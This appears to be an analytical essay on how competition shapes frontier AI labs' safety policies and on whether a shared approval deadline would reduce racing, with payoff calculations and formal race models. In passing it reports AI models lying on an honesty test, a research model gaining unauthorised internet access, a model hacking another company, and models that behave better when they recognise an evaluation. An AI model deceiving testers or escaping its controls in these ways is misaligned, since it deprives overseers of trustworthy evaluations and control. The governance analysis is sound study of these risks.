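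Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the company's own deadline. One unusually clear rule in it barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for writing code. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do, than in one that only answers questions. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, just under the limit.

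Publishing a document late does not by itself show competitive pressure, because a company under no pressure might also give the work a low priority. But xAI had set the limit itself, and a week later it narrowed the rule rather than hold back a product. Commercial interest is a plausible reason for that choice, but it is unknown whether fear of a particular rival played any part.

Google's cases concern the publication of test results. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google called the release experimental and published the card in April. A more complicated dispute arose in February 2026 over Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on a problem. On 12 February Google released an updated version that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with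 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published a model card for its Deep Think update. A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that people had used a frontier model for seven days before the public could see its evaluation.

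A higher score alone would not prove this, because a model can improve greatly when given more time for each answer. Even if that explained the score, Google's framework would seem to require a fresh evaluation, since it refers to performance and not only to new models. Google says it did the tests. If so, its fault was not publishing the results in time, which is less serious than not testing. Google did not mention a competitor in any of its answers.

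### Releases timed against a rival

Developers watch each other's releases closely. In December 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared a "code red" in response to Google's release of Gemini 3, and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. The episode shows how quickly a rival's release can change a company's priorities, but it doesn't show whether safety suffered, because a company can move people from advertising or new products to its main chatbot without shortening any safety tests. The companies also compete over the timing of announcements, as they did with their results in the 2025 mathematics olympiad.

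On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time. One company may have chosen its release date because of the other's, but the shared date alone doesn't show which one did, or whether either skipped any work to be ready. A company could finish its tests, hold the model for two weeks, and release it on the day that would draw the most attention away from a rival.

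New models also appear so often that some launches will coincide by chance. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released two models called Hydrogen and Neon.

There is better evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's own policy appeared to require. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, High capability means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards. But Gallagher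 points out that on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

The missing safeguards were those against misalignment. In its defense, OpenAI said that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

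The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading a little support, because its table of thresholds mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the cybersecurity risk. But the column of required safeguards does not mention it, and unconditionally requires High-standard protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The requirement therefore applied to use of the model by OpenAI's own staff, even before any sale. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards depended on an ability that it could not reliably measure.

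No independent body existed to settle the question before the model went on sale. OpenAI's stated reason was its reading of the rule, and nothing published shows that it chose that reading to meet a date, though the same-day launch makes a competitive motive easy to imagine.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI did so in April 2025. Under a section of the *Preparedness Framework* on marginal risk, it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. (Critical capability, the level above High, brings a qualitatively new kind of threat.) OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

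- It judges that lowering the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain how to carry out a cyberattack, OpenAI's model protects few people by refusing to, and the refusal still inconveniences security staff who have legitimate reasons to ask.

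The argument's weakness is that the least careful company helps decide what counts as acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60. The third condition would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards until they stop only 61. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition, at a time when it would gain from deciding that it has. A second model can also add to the danger even if it is slightly safer than the first, because attackers may succeed with one where they failed with the other.

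The third condition limits the damage. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to remain more protective than the other. OpenAI says this condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Fortune (2025) reported that the clause nevertheless drew immediate criticism.

OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its ordinary decisions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and must consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI has promised to announce any change it makes under the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell when it uses it. They would find it much harder to see how much a rival's conduct had influenced a routine judgement.

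Anthropic's change went further because it removed an existing promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Later versions before 3.0 kept this commitment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

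The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for weakening its safety rules, in a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company's statement is fairly strong evidence that competition influenced the decision, because a company has little to gain from admitting this. Other considerations may still have mattered more, and the company may have cited competition because it was the most respectable reason.

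Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to add protections while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise because of competition it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

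Anthropic replaced the old promise by separating what it would do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also made three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, by which Anthropic roughly means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
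|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
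| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in a close race where at least one competitor has weak protections, so the table has no row for that case. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment, even if all the others have strong protections. Anthropic also concedes that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in.

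The second commitment is what one would expect from a firm in a stag hunt. A common rule could therefore work better than the policy's loose wording suggests, because a regulator that held every developer to the same tests would give Anthropic the evidence it says it needs. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

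The old policy may also have affected Anthropic's tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, said the threat of a pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of this pressure. His account, which Gallagher reports, describes how competition could influence an evaluation even if no one shortened it, because staff would know which result would hurt the company commercially.

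The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company founded to promote safety would have to act as if it wanted profit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic concluded that it had broken its word. He found the explanation of competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong.

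The law did not prevent the change. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, which left the fuller policy voluntary. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise legal commitments. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on catastrophic risk and deal with differing legal requirements elsewhere. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, and the appendix on competitors was still in it.

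### Pauses and withheld models

In the second half of 2026, developers several times gave up speed for safety. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.) By 18 August it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because its unreleased model Astra had come close to Critical capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. That was a considerable sacrifice, because developers need computing power to compete.

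On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The August pause was therefore broadly in line with an existing rule, and it came just after the company had seen the danger at first hand.

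The next pause followed another incident, on 20 September, when a research model in training used a faulty network setting to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which draws on the company's own account. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

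News broke on 28 September that OpenAI would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). This is a clear case of a developer holding back a finished or nearly finished product in a close race. The commercial loss was limited, however, as OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, less than eight weeks later. Mowshowitz judged that model level with Anthropic's new model on one index of capability and three points behind on another.

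Meta also delayed a version of its Muse model in 2026. In August it had disclosed that Muse hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a cybersecurity test let the model reach the internet.

Anthropic's postponement of its next training run until at least January is harder to explain as a reaction to events. Amodei said that it was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also held back some advanced models from general release and limited the internal use of another while tests continued. Smaller research projects carried on, and Anthropic had a new product to sell during the delay because it had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. It still gave up training time in a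 close race, nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

These cases show that competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping. OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company or evaded its controls, when the likely harm from a further accident had become much clearer. In terms of Choi and colleagues' model, the expected loss from moving early had grown, and the reward for being first no longer outweighed it. The pauses were also short. From September onwards, a company that slowed down also had some reason to hope that others would too, because several of their leaders had publicly called for a slower pace (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

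Many of the companies' own employees doubted that this restraint would last. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is evidence of what insiders expected, which had not yet happened. OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

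One idea under discussion was for companies to stop selling their most advanced models and use them only internally. That would remove the pressure to meet a release date, but companies would still gain an advantage from using the models themselves. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. The company plans to try waiting 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances its capabilities help develop more powerful successors. Amodei has proposed a longer initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

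## How a shared deadline changes the calculation

A company that cuts corners accepts a higher risk of failing its evaluation to release earlier, but a shared deadline rules out releasing earlier. Simple algebra shows how large the effect could be and what it depends on.

### The value of a head start

Suppose a company has almost finished a frontier model. It can complete its safety work, or it can skip some of that work and submit the model sooner. Its choice depends on four quantities:

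- V is the value of an approved model that goes on sale on the common date.
- L is the extra value of an earlier release.
- p is the chance that the model passes the evaluation after careful work.
- q is the chance that it passes after rushed work.

Assume for now that a model that fails is worth nothing, and that careful work costs the company only time. Under a first-come rule, the company can expect pV if it takes care and q(V + L) if it rushes. Rushing pays if:

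q(V + L) > pV

Under a shared deadline the model goes on sale on the same day either way, so L disappears. Rushing then pays only if:

qV > pV

This cannot be true as long as careful work improves the chance of passing.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is $20 billion, L is $5 billion, p is 0.9 and q is 0.8. Under a first-come rule, rushing is worth 0.8 × 25, or $20 billion, and careful work is worth 0.9 × 20, or $18 billion, so the company rushes. Under a shared deadline, rushing is worth $16 billion and careful work is still worth $18 billion, so the company finishes its safety work. With the same chances of passing, the company would finish its safety work under a first-come rule only if the head start were worth less than $2.5 billion.

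This leaves out what the rival does. Suppose a model loses $5 billion of its value if an approved rival is already on sale, and two companies that both rush reach the market together. A careful company facing a rushing rival has an 80 per cent chance of coming second to an approved model. Its own model is then worth $16 billion on average if it passes, or $14.4 billion allowing for the chance that it fails. The table gives the company's expected value in billions of dollars, ignoring any extra sales it would make if its rival failed.

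| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First-come rule, company takes care** | 18 | 14.4 |
| **First-come rule, company rushes** | 20 | 16 |
| **Shared deadline, company takes care** | 18 | 18 |
| **Shared deadline, company rushes** | 16 | 16 |

With these figures, a first-come rule creates a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies end up with $16 billion when they could have had $18 billion. Under the shared deadline, careful work is worth $2 billion more to a company whether its rival rushes or not, so the company can choose it without trusting the rival or knowing how much testing the rival is doing.

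Among the economic models, the closest match to a shared deadline is Gan's case in which the commercial prize does not depend on arrival dates. In his main example, a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. If the prize is instead awarded by lottery, the share of computing power each company devotes to capability research falls from 50 per cent to 0.33 per cent. The dangerous period lasts 55 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. The companies still move faster than they would under a common rule on research, because none of them bears the whole danger.

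A shared deadline would probably achieve less than this. Companies would start selling on the same date, but one of them may have had a working model for months, so the deadline weakens the contest without removing it. When Gan makes a head start half as decisive, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 49 per cent. Removing half of the advantage therefore brings less than half of the benefit in this scenario.

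### What approval has to control

The calculation assumes that a company earns nothing from its model without approval. If a quarter of the $20 billion came from markets outside the regulator's reach, passing the evaluation would affect only the other $15 billion. The advantage of careful work would fall from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, and the company could still get a head start in the unregulated markets. This is why Larks's plan relies heavily on access to American customers.

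A second attempt has a similar effect. Suppose a company whose model fails can repair it and sell it some months later, when it is worth R. The advantage of careful work is then:

(p − q)(V − R)

If the repaired model is worth $15 billion, careful work is worth only $0.5 billion more than rushed work. A company would rush if doing so saved more than that on staff and computing power. A regulator could make failure more expensive by making companies wait longer to resubmit. But Larks also wants to reassure companies that the worst they face is delay, and a shorter delay means they lose less by failing.

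A company may also decide not to submit its model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* imagined a company about to make a sudden advance in algorithms. Even without approval, the company might have a model that did existing tasks with a tenth to a hundredth of the resources, which would give it a large commercial lead. It would also be tempted to use the model for its own research.

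Internal use weakens the incentive to take care when rushing gives the company more months of it. In the invented example, the company rushes even under a shared deadline once those extra months are worth more than $2 billion. If the company gets the same benefit from internal use whether or not its model passes, that benefit cancels out and doesn't affect the decision.

### What the test has to detect

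Careful work improves the chance of passing only if the evaluation can distinguish it from rushed work. In the model by Choi and colleagues, an imperfect test detects a share β of unsafe models, so an AI model with probability λ of being unsafe has a 1 − βλ chance of passing. If careful work leaves a 10 per cent chance that the AI model is unsafe and rushed work leaves a 20 per cent chance, a perfect test (β = 1) gives the values of p and q used above, and a weaker test brings them closer together.

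| Share of unsafe models that the test detects | p | q | Advantage of careful work under a shared deadline | Chance that an approved, rushed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | $2 billion | 0% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | $1 billion | 11% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | nothing | 20% |

The test gives the company its commercial reason to take care. If the test detects nothing, p equals q and that reason disappears. Under a shared deadline the company also gains nothing from rushing, but careful work usually costs more, so even a small saving would be enough to make it cut corners.

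A demanding enough test could prevent rushing even without a shared deadline. In the original example, with a first-come rule and a head start worth $5 billion, the company would take care if rushing lowered its chance of passing to less than 0.72. Under a shared deadline, any chance below 0.9 is enough, provided that careful work costs nothing extra. The regulator can therefore use a test that distinguishes less sharply between careful and rushed work. This is useful when some models can recognise an evaluation and behave better during it, though such a test will also let more unsafe models through.

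Better safety work reduces the risk less if the race continues. Gan considers what would happen if companies learned how to make AI safe 25 per cent faster. If they kept developing AI at the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But each month of delay would then prevent less harm, so racing companies would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, and the probability would fall only to 66 per cent. This is an argument for combining tests and safety research with a shared deadline, since they address the danger at a given speed and the deadline weakens one of the reasons for going faster.

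A company also has reason to prepare for whatever the regulator measures. If the tests cover cyberattacks thoroughly and deception poorly, a company with five spare months will probably spend more of that time on reducing the risk of cyberattacks than on reducing deception. It may also train the model to do well on the tests without making it safer in use. Keeping some tests secret, as Larks suggests, would make this harder.

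### Forbidding early release

In the two-period model of Choi and colleagues, each of two firms either deploys immediately or tests first. If a regulator forbade deployment in the first period, both firms would test their models, and those whose models passed would start selling at the same time in the second period. Neither firm could deploy early, so the market share that an early firm would keep would no longer affect the decision.

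If the test is perfect and deploying an untested model loses money on average, forbidding early release always maximises the firms' joint profit. In the earlier illustration, when a firm that released early could keep 80 per cent of the market, the rule raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.34 to 0.44, and no unsafe model reaches customers. At 70 per cent, the rule prevents the race that could have started if each firm feared the other would release early, and at 60 per cent it changes nothing.

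The rule costs the firms money when their models are likely enough to be safe. With a liability of 5, deploying an untested model is profitable on average if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 17 per cent. Both firms would then want to start selling immediately. Society might still prefer them to wait, because a catastrophe could do far more harm than the firms have to pay for.

Imperfect tests make the choice harder, because deployment reveals faults that the test misses. If both firms' models carry exactly the same risk, and both periods have equal weight, immediate deployment gives the higher joint profit when:

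λ < 1/(1 + β²L)

Here L is the firm's liability, not the value of a head start. When L is 5, the firms are jointly better off deploying early if the chance of an unsafe model is below 17 per cent with a perfect test, 20 per cent with a test that detects nine in ten unsafe models, and 26 per cent with one that detects three in four. Firms learn more from customers when the test detects fewer unsafe models.

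Waiting may still be worthwhile for society, even though the firms lose by it. In the earlier example of two firms that each wait for the other, deploying immediately would give both a somewhat higher expected payoff, but with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both wait, an unsafe model reaches the market only when at least one of the two tests misses the fault, and the risk falls to about 11 per cent. Under the model's welfare formula, waiting is better for society if the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 5.3 times the benefit that a safe product brings to firms and consumers in one period. By deploying early, the firms would learn for certain whether their models were safe, but if a model was unsafe, they would find out through a catastrophe.

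Choi and colleagues identify an exception even when the potential harm is very large. Waiting moves the danger into the second period, so if that period counts for much more than the first, it can be better to discover the fault early. This happens, for example, if the second period has twice the weight of the first and the test misses half of unsafe models. A six-month delay would not normally make later harm count twice as much, but it might if far more people depended on the model by then.

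A regulator could still learn some of what early deployment would reveal by allowing a small release before the approval date. When the two models share the same risk, the regulator can learn as much from one firm's deployment as from two. But the firm chosen to go first would start gaining customers and data, which would restore part of the head start. Larks's proposal to give outside parties limited access during the evaluation avoids this problem if they can use every submitted model on the same terms. Limited access would reveal less than a full release, because a few testers cannot reproduce everything that millions of customers do.

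### What happens to a company in the lead

A company loses most from a shared deadline when it is so far ahead that it could complete its safety work and still release first. In the original example, such a company could expect 0.9 × 25, or $22.5 billion, under a first-come rule. If rushing would add nothing to its head start, it has no reason to skip safety work. The shared deadline then reduces its expected value to $18 billion without making it more careful. A shared deadline does more good when companies are close, because a few weeks of skipped work can decide who releases first. Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American developers suggests that close races are usual.

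Larks concedes that the plan does not secure the position of the current leaders, which will disappoint anyone who thinks they are the most responsible developers. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* presents it as an advantage that no single company becomes too powerful when many have approved models at the same time. The effect on safety depends partly on who would otherwise have led. The deadline takes away a reckless leader's reward for being ahead, but if the most careful company was ahead, it lets less careful rivals start selling on the same day, and some customers will choose their models.

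The leader still has the months before the cut-off date. If it spent them on further safety work and this raised its chance of passing from 90 to 95 per cent, it would gain an expected $1 billion in the example.

A company that would narrowly miss the cut-off date by working carefully faces much stronger pressure to rush. Suppose careful work would take until August, and a model that misses the group is worth $15 billion instead of $20 billion. Waiting until August is worth 0.9 × 15, or $13.5 billion, while rushing to meet the June date is worth 0.8 × 20, or $16 billion, so the company rushes. In the two-player laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind also drove unsafe development. The shared deadline protects a company from falling behind only if it can finish its safety work by the cut-off date.

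A leader that loses its lead may also become more willing to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows as that firm moves further past the threshold. If the danger is great enough, the firms can sustain a pattern in which the follower races to catch up, while the leader advances only to a certain point and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause. At intermediate levels of danger, they may follow this pattern or race, and when the danger is low they only race.

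Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can conceal new capabilities until it deploys them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond. This is a problem for a shared deadline, which deliberately delays deployment. A model finished on 31 January stays off the market for 11 months, and one finished on 29 June for six. The cap on training runs in Larks's plan would limit how far a company could get ahead in that time. Their result also supports telling rivals what each company has built internally, long before anyone can buy it.

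### A fixed interval for each model

A reader of Larks's post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a way to remove the incentive to rush without making every company follow the same calendar. The regulator could raise the cap on training runs smoothly, or in small weekly or monthly steps, and give each model a fixed interval for training and evaluation. A company that started in March would then release later than one that started in January, but neither could release sooner by finishing early.

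A fixed interval before release removes the advantage of training faster only if it begins when training starts. Suppose every model goes on sale 12 months after the registered start of its training run. A company that trains its model in one month and a company that takes six will both wait the full year, so the faster one gains no sales. If the regulator instead fixes only the evaluation period, at six months from submission, the faster company releases five months earlier. The regulator would therefore have to verify when each training run began. Companies could also do more of their preparation before the official start, as they could under the common calendar.

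Larks had not considered a continuously rising cap and gave a mixed reply. One advantage was that tests might remain valid more easily, because each new model would be only slightly larger than those used to develop the tests. If the cap tripled each year, as in the reader's example, the regulator on the common calendar would be testing models in July up to three times the size of the latest approved ones. With a smooth cap and a 12-month interval, half of it for training, a newly submitted model would have started six months after the newest approved model and could be about 1.7 times as large.

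Larks's main objection was that companies would want to train quickly to launch a model before it became outdated. With a truly fixed interval, training faster would not lead to an earlier launch, so this objection applies mainly if the interval covers only evaluation. Companies would still face a difficult choice about when to start. A company that starts early gets to market sooner, but a rival that starts a month later may use slightly more computing power and overtake it. On the common calendar, every company that starts in January works under the same cap, and its model remains in the newest approved group for a year.

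Larks also pointed out that with staggered submissions, the regulator would no longer evaluate models side by side. In a common group, it can give every model the same tests in the same months and see whether one deceives its testers more than the others do. If submissions were staggered, it would have to compare results from different versions of the tests. Companies might also have less incentive to look for faults in their rivals' models if those models were not competing for approval on the same day.

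With a fixed interval, a company that needs another month for safety work can take it and release a month later, an advantage the reply did not mention. It does not lose its place in a group by missing a date in June, so the company in the earlier example would have much less reason to submit an unfinished model. The delay would still cost it a month of sales and give a rival that started at the same time a month's head start.

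## Competing on performance before the deadline

A common approval date ends the contest to be first, but companies still compete to have the best model on that date. Customers will choose between the approved models by how well they write code, answer questions or carry out long tasks. The staff, computing power and time that a company uses for safety cannot also be used to improve these abilities. A company that could finish early may therefore spend the remaining months on capability, and the extra time may do little for its safety work.

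### The value of a better model

The worked example, with a model worth $20 billion and chances of passing of p = 0.9 after careful work and q = 0.8 after rushed work, assumed that cutting corners only saves time. Suppose instead that the company uses that time to improve the model, which raises its value by a share g. Under a shared deadline, cutting corners then pays if:

q(1 + g) > p

With these figures, cutting corners is worth more than careful work only if g is above 12.5 per cent. If the improved model is worth 5 per cent more, cutting corners is worth 0.8 × $21 billion, or $16.8 billion. Careful work is worth $18 billion, so the company takes care. If the improved model is worth 20 per cent more, cutting corners is worth $19.2 billion, so the company skips the safety work even though it cannot release any sooner.

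Under a first-come rule, a company that skips a month of safety work can either release a month earlier or spend the month improving its model. A shared deadline still removes the first option. The $5 billion head start in the example is as tempting as a 25 per cent improvement, since either makes cutting corners worth $20 billion. If the month would improve the model by only 10 per cent, the deadline is enough to make the company do the safety work, but if it would improve the model by 20 per cent, the company skips the safety work anyway and spends the month on the model.

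A weak test makes this problem worse. If the test detects only half of unsafe models, the chance of passing becomes 0.95 for a careful model and 0.90 for a rushed one, and an improvement of 5.6 per cent is enough to make cutting corners worthwhile. If it detects none, any improvement is enough. To outweigh a 25 per cent improvement, the regulator would need a test that a rushed model passes less than 72 per cent of the time, which is as demanding as the test needed under the first-come rule.

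A company with months to spare before the cut-off date faces a similar choice. In the earlier example, a leader gained an expected $1 billion by using its extra time to raise its chance of passing from 90 to 95 per cent. It would gain more by spending that time on capability if doing so raised the model's value by more than about 5.6 per cent.

Much of the benefit of a better model comes from taking sales from rivals. Suppose a company that cut corners takes $4 billion of sales from a company that took care when both their models are on sale. If both made the same choice, neither gains. The table gives a company's expected value under a shared deadline, in billions of dollars, again ignoring any extra sales it would make if its rival failed.

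| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes care** | 18.0 | 15.1 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 18.9 | 16.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the first-come rule created. With these chances of passing, it appears once the better model takes more than about $2.8 billion from the other.

A common date could even make it more important to have the best model. Under Larks's plan, customers can compare all the new models directly on the approval date. A company that comes second may have to wait a long time for another chance, whereas under a first-come rule it could release an improved model within weeks.

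### A contest decided by score

The best-known formal model of the AI race is already a contest of this kind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. (The paper came out as a technical report and appeared in a journal in 2016.) Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is:

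score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to zero, dropping precautions is almost the only way to win, and every team drops all of them.

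Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues consider this close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams choose the same level of safety, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth es to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

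s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

Information about capability usually makes the contest more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to compensate. If all teams know each other's capability, the most capable always wins, but it has to be reckless enough to discourage the runner-up. If the leader's safety is s and its lead in capability is Δ, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Its chance of success would then be about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is enmity. It therefore stops trying to overtake when the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.1, which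 means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case where μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams does not always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

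In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score wins. They describe this team as the first to build its AI, but the model contains no finishing times. The score could equally measure how good each team's AI is on a common date, such as 30 June, without changing the formulas. A common date would therefore leave the danger in this model intact as long as the highest score took the whole prize.

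A shared deadline might still help by making it less harmful to lose. A company with the second-best model could start selling on the same day as the winner, so it would have less reason to see the winner's success as a disaster for itself, which would lower the enmity between them. With two teams, μ at 1 and neither team's capability known, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero.

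The model in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include any evaluation before release. A reader discussing the paper on LessWrong suggested adding a government regulator. A regulator that refused unsafe AI systems would prevent some disasters, but it might also make developers less careful. If a company expects the regulator to catch its mistakes, the worst outcome it fears is lost sales, which is better for it than a catastrophe.

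### When a small lead does not win everything

The 2018 LessWrong post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, written with help from Nuño Sempere, argues that models of this type produce alarming results because they unrealistically let a tiny change in effort decide who wins. In its simplest example, two players divide equal resources between safety and capability, and whoever spends more on capability wins. A player who is just behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by moving a tiny amount of effort from safety to capability. The extra risk is tiny and the reward is large, so the player always does this, and the other player then does the same.

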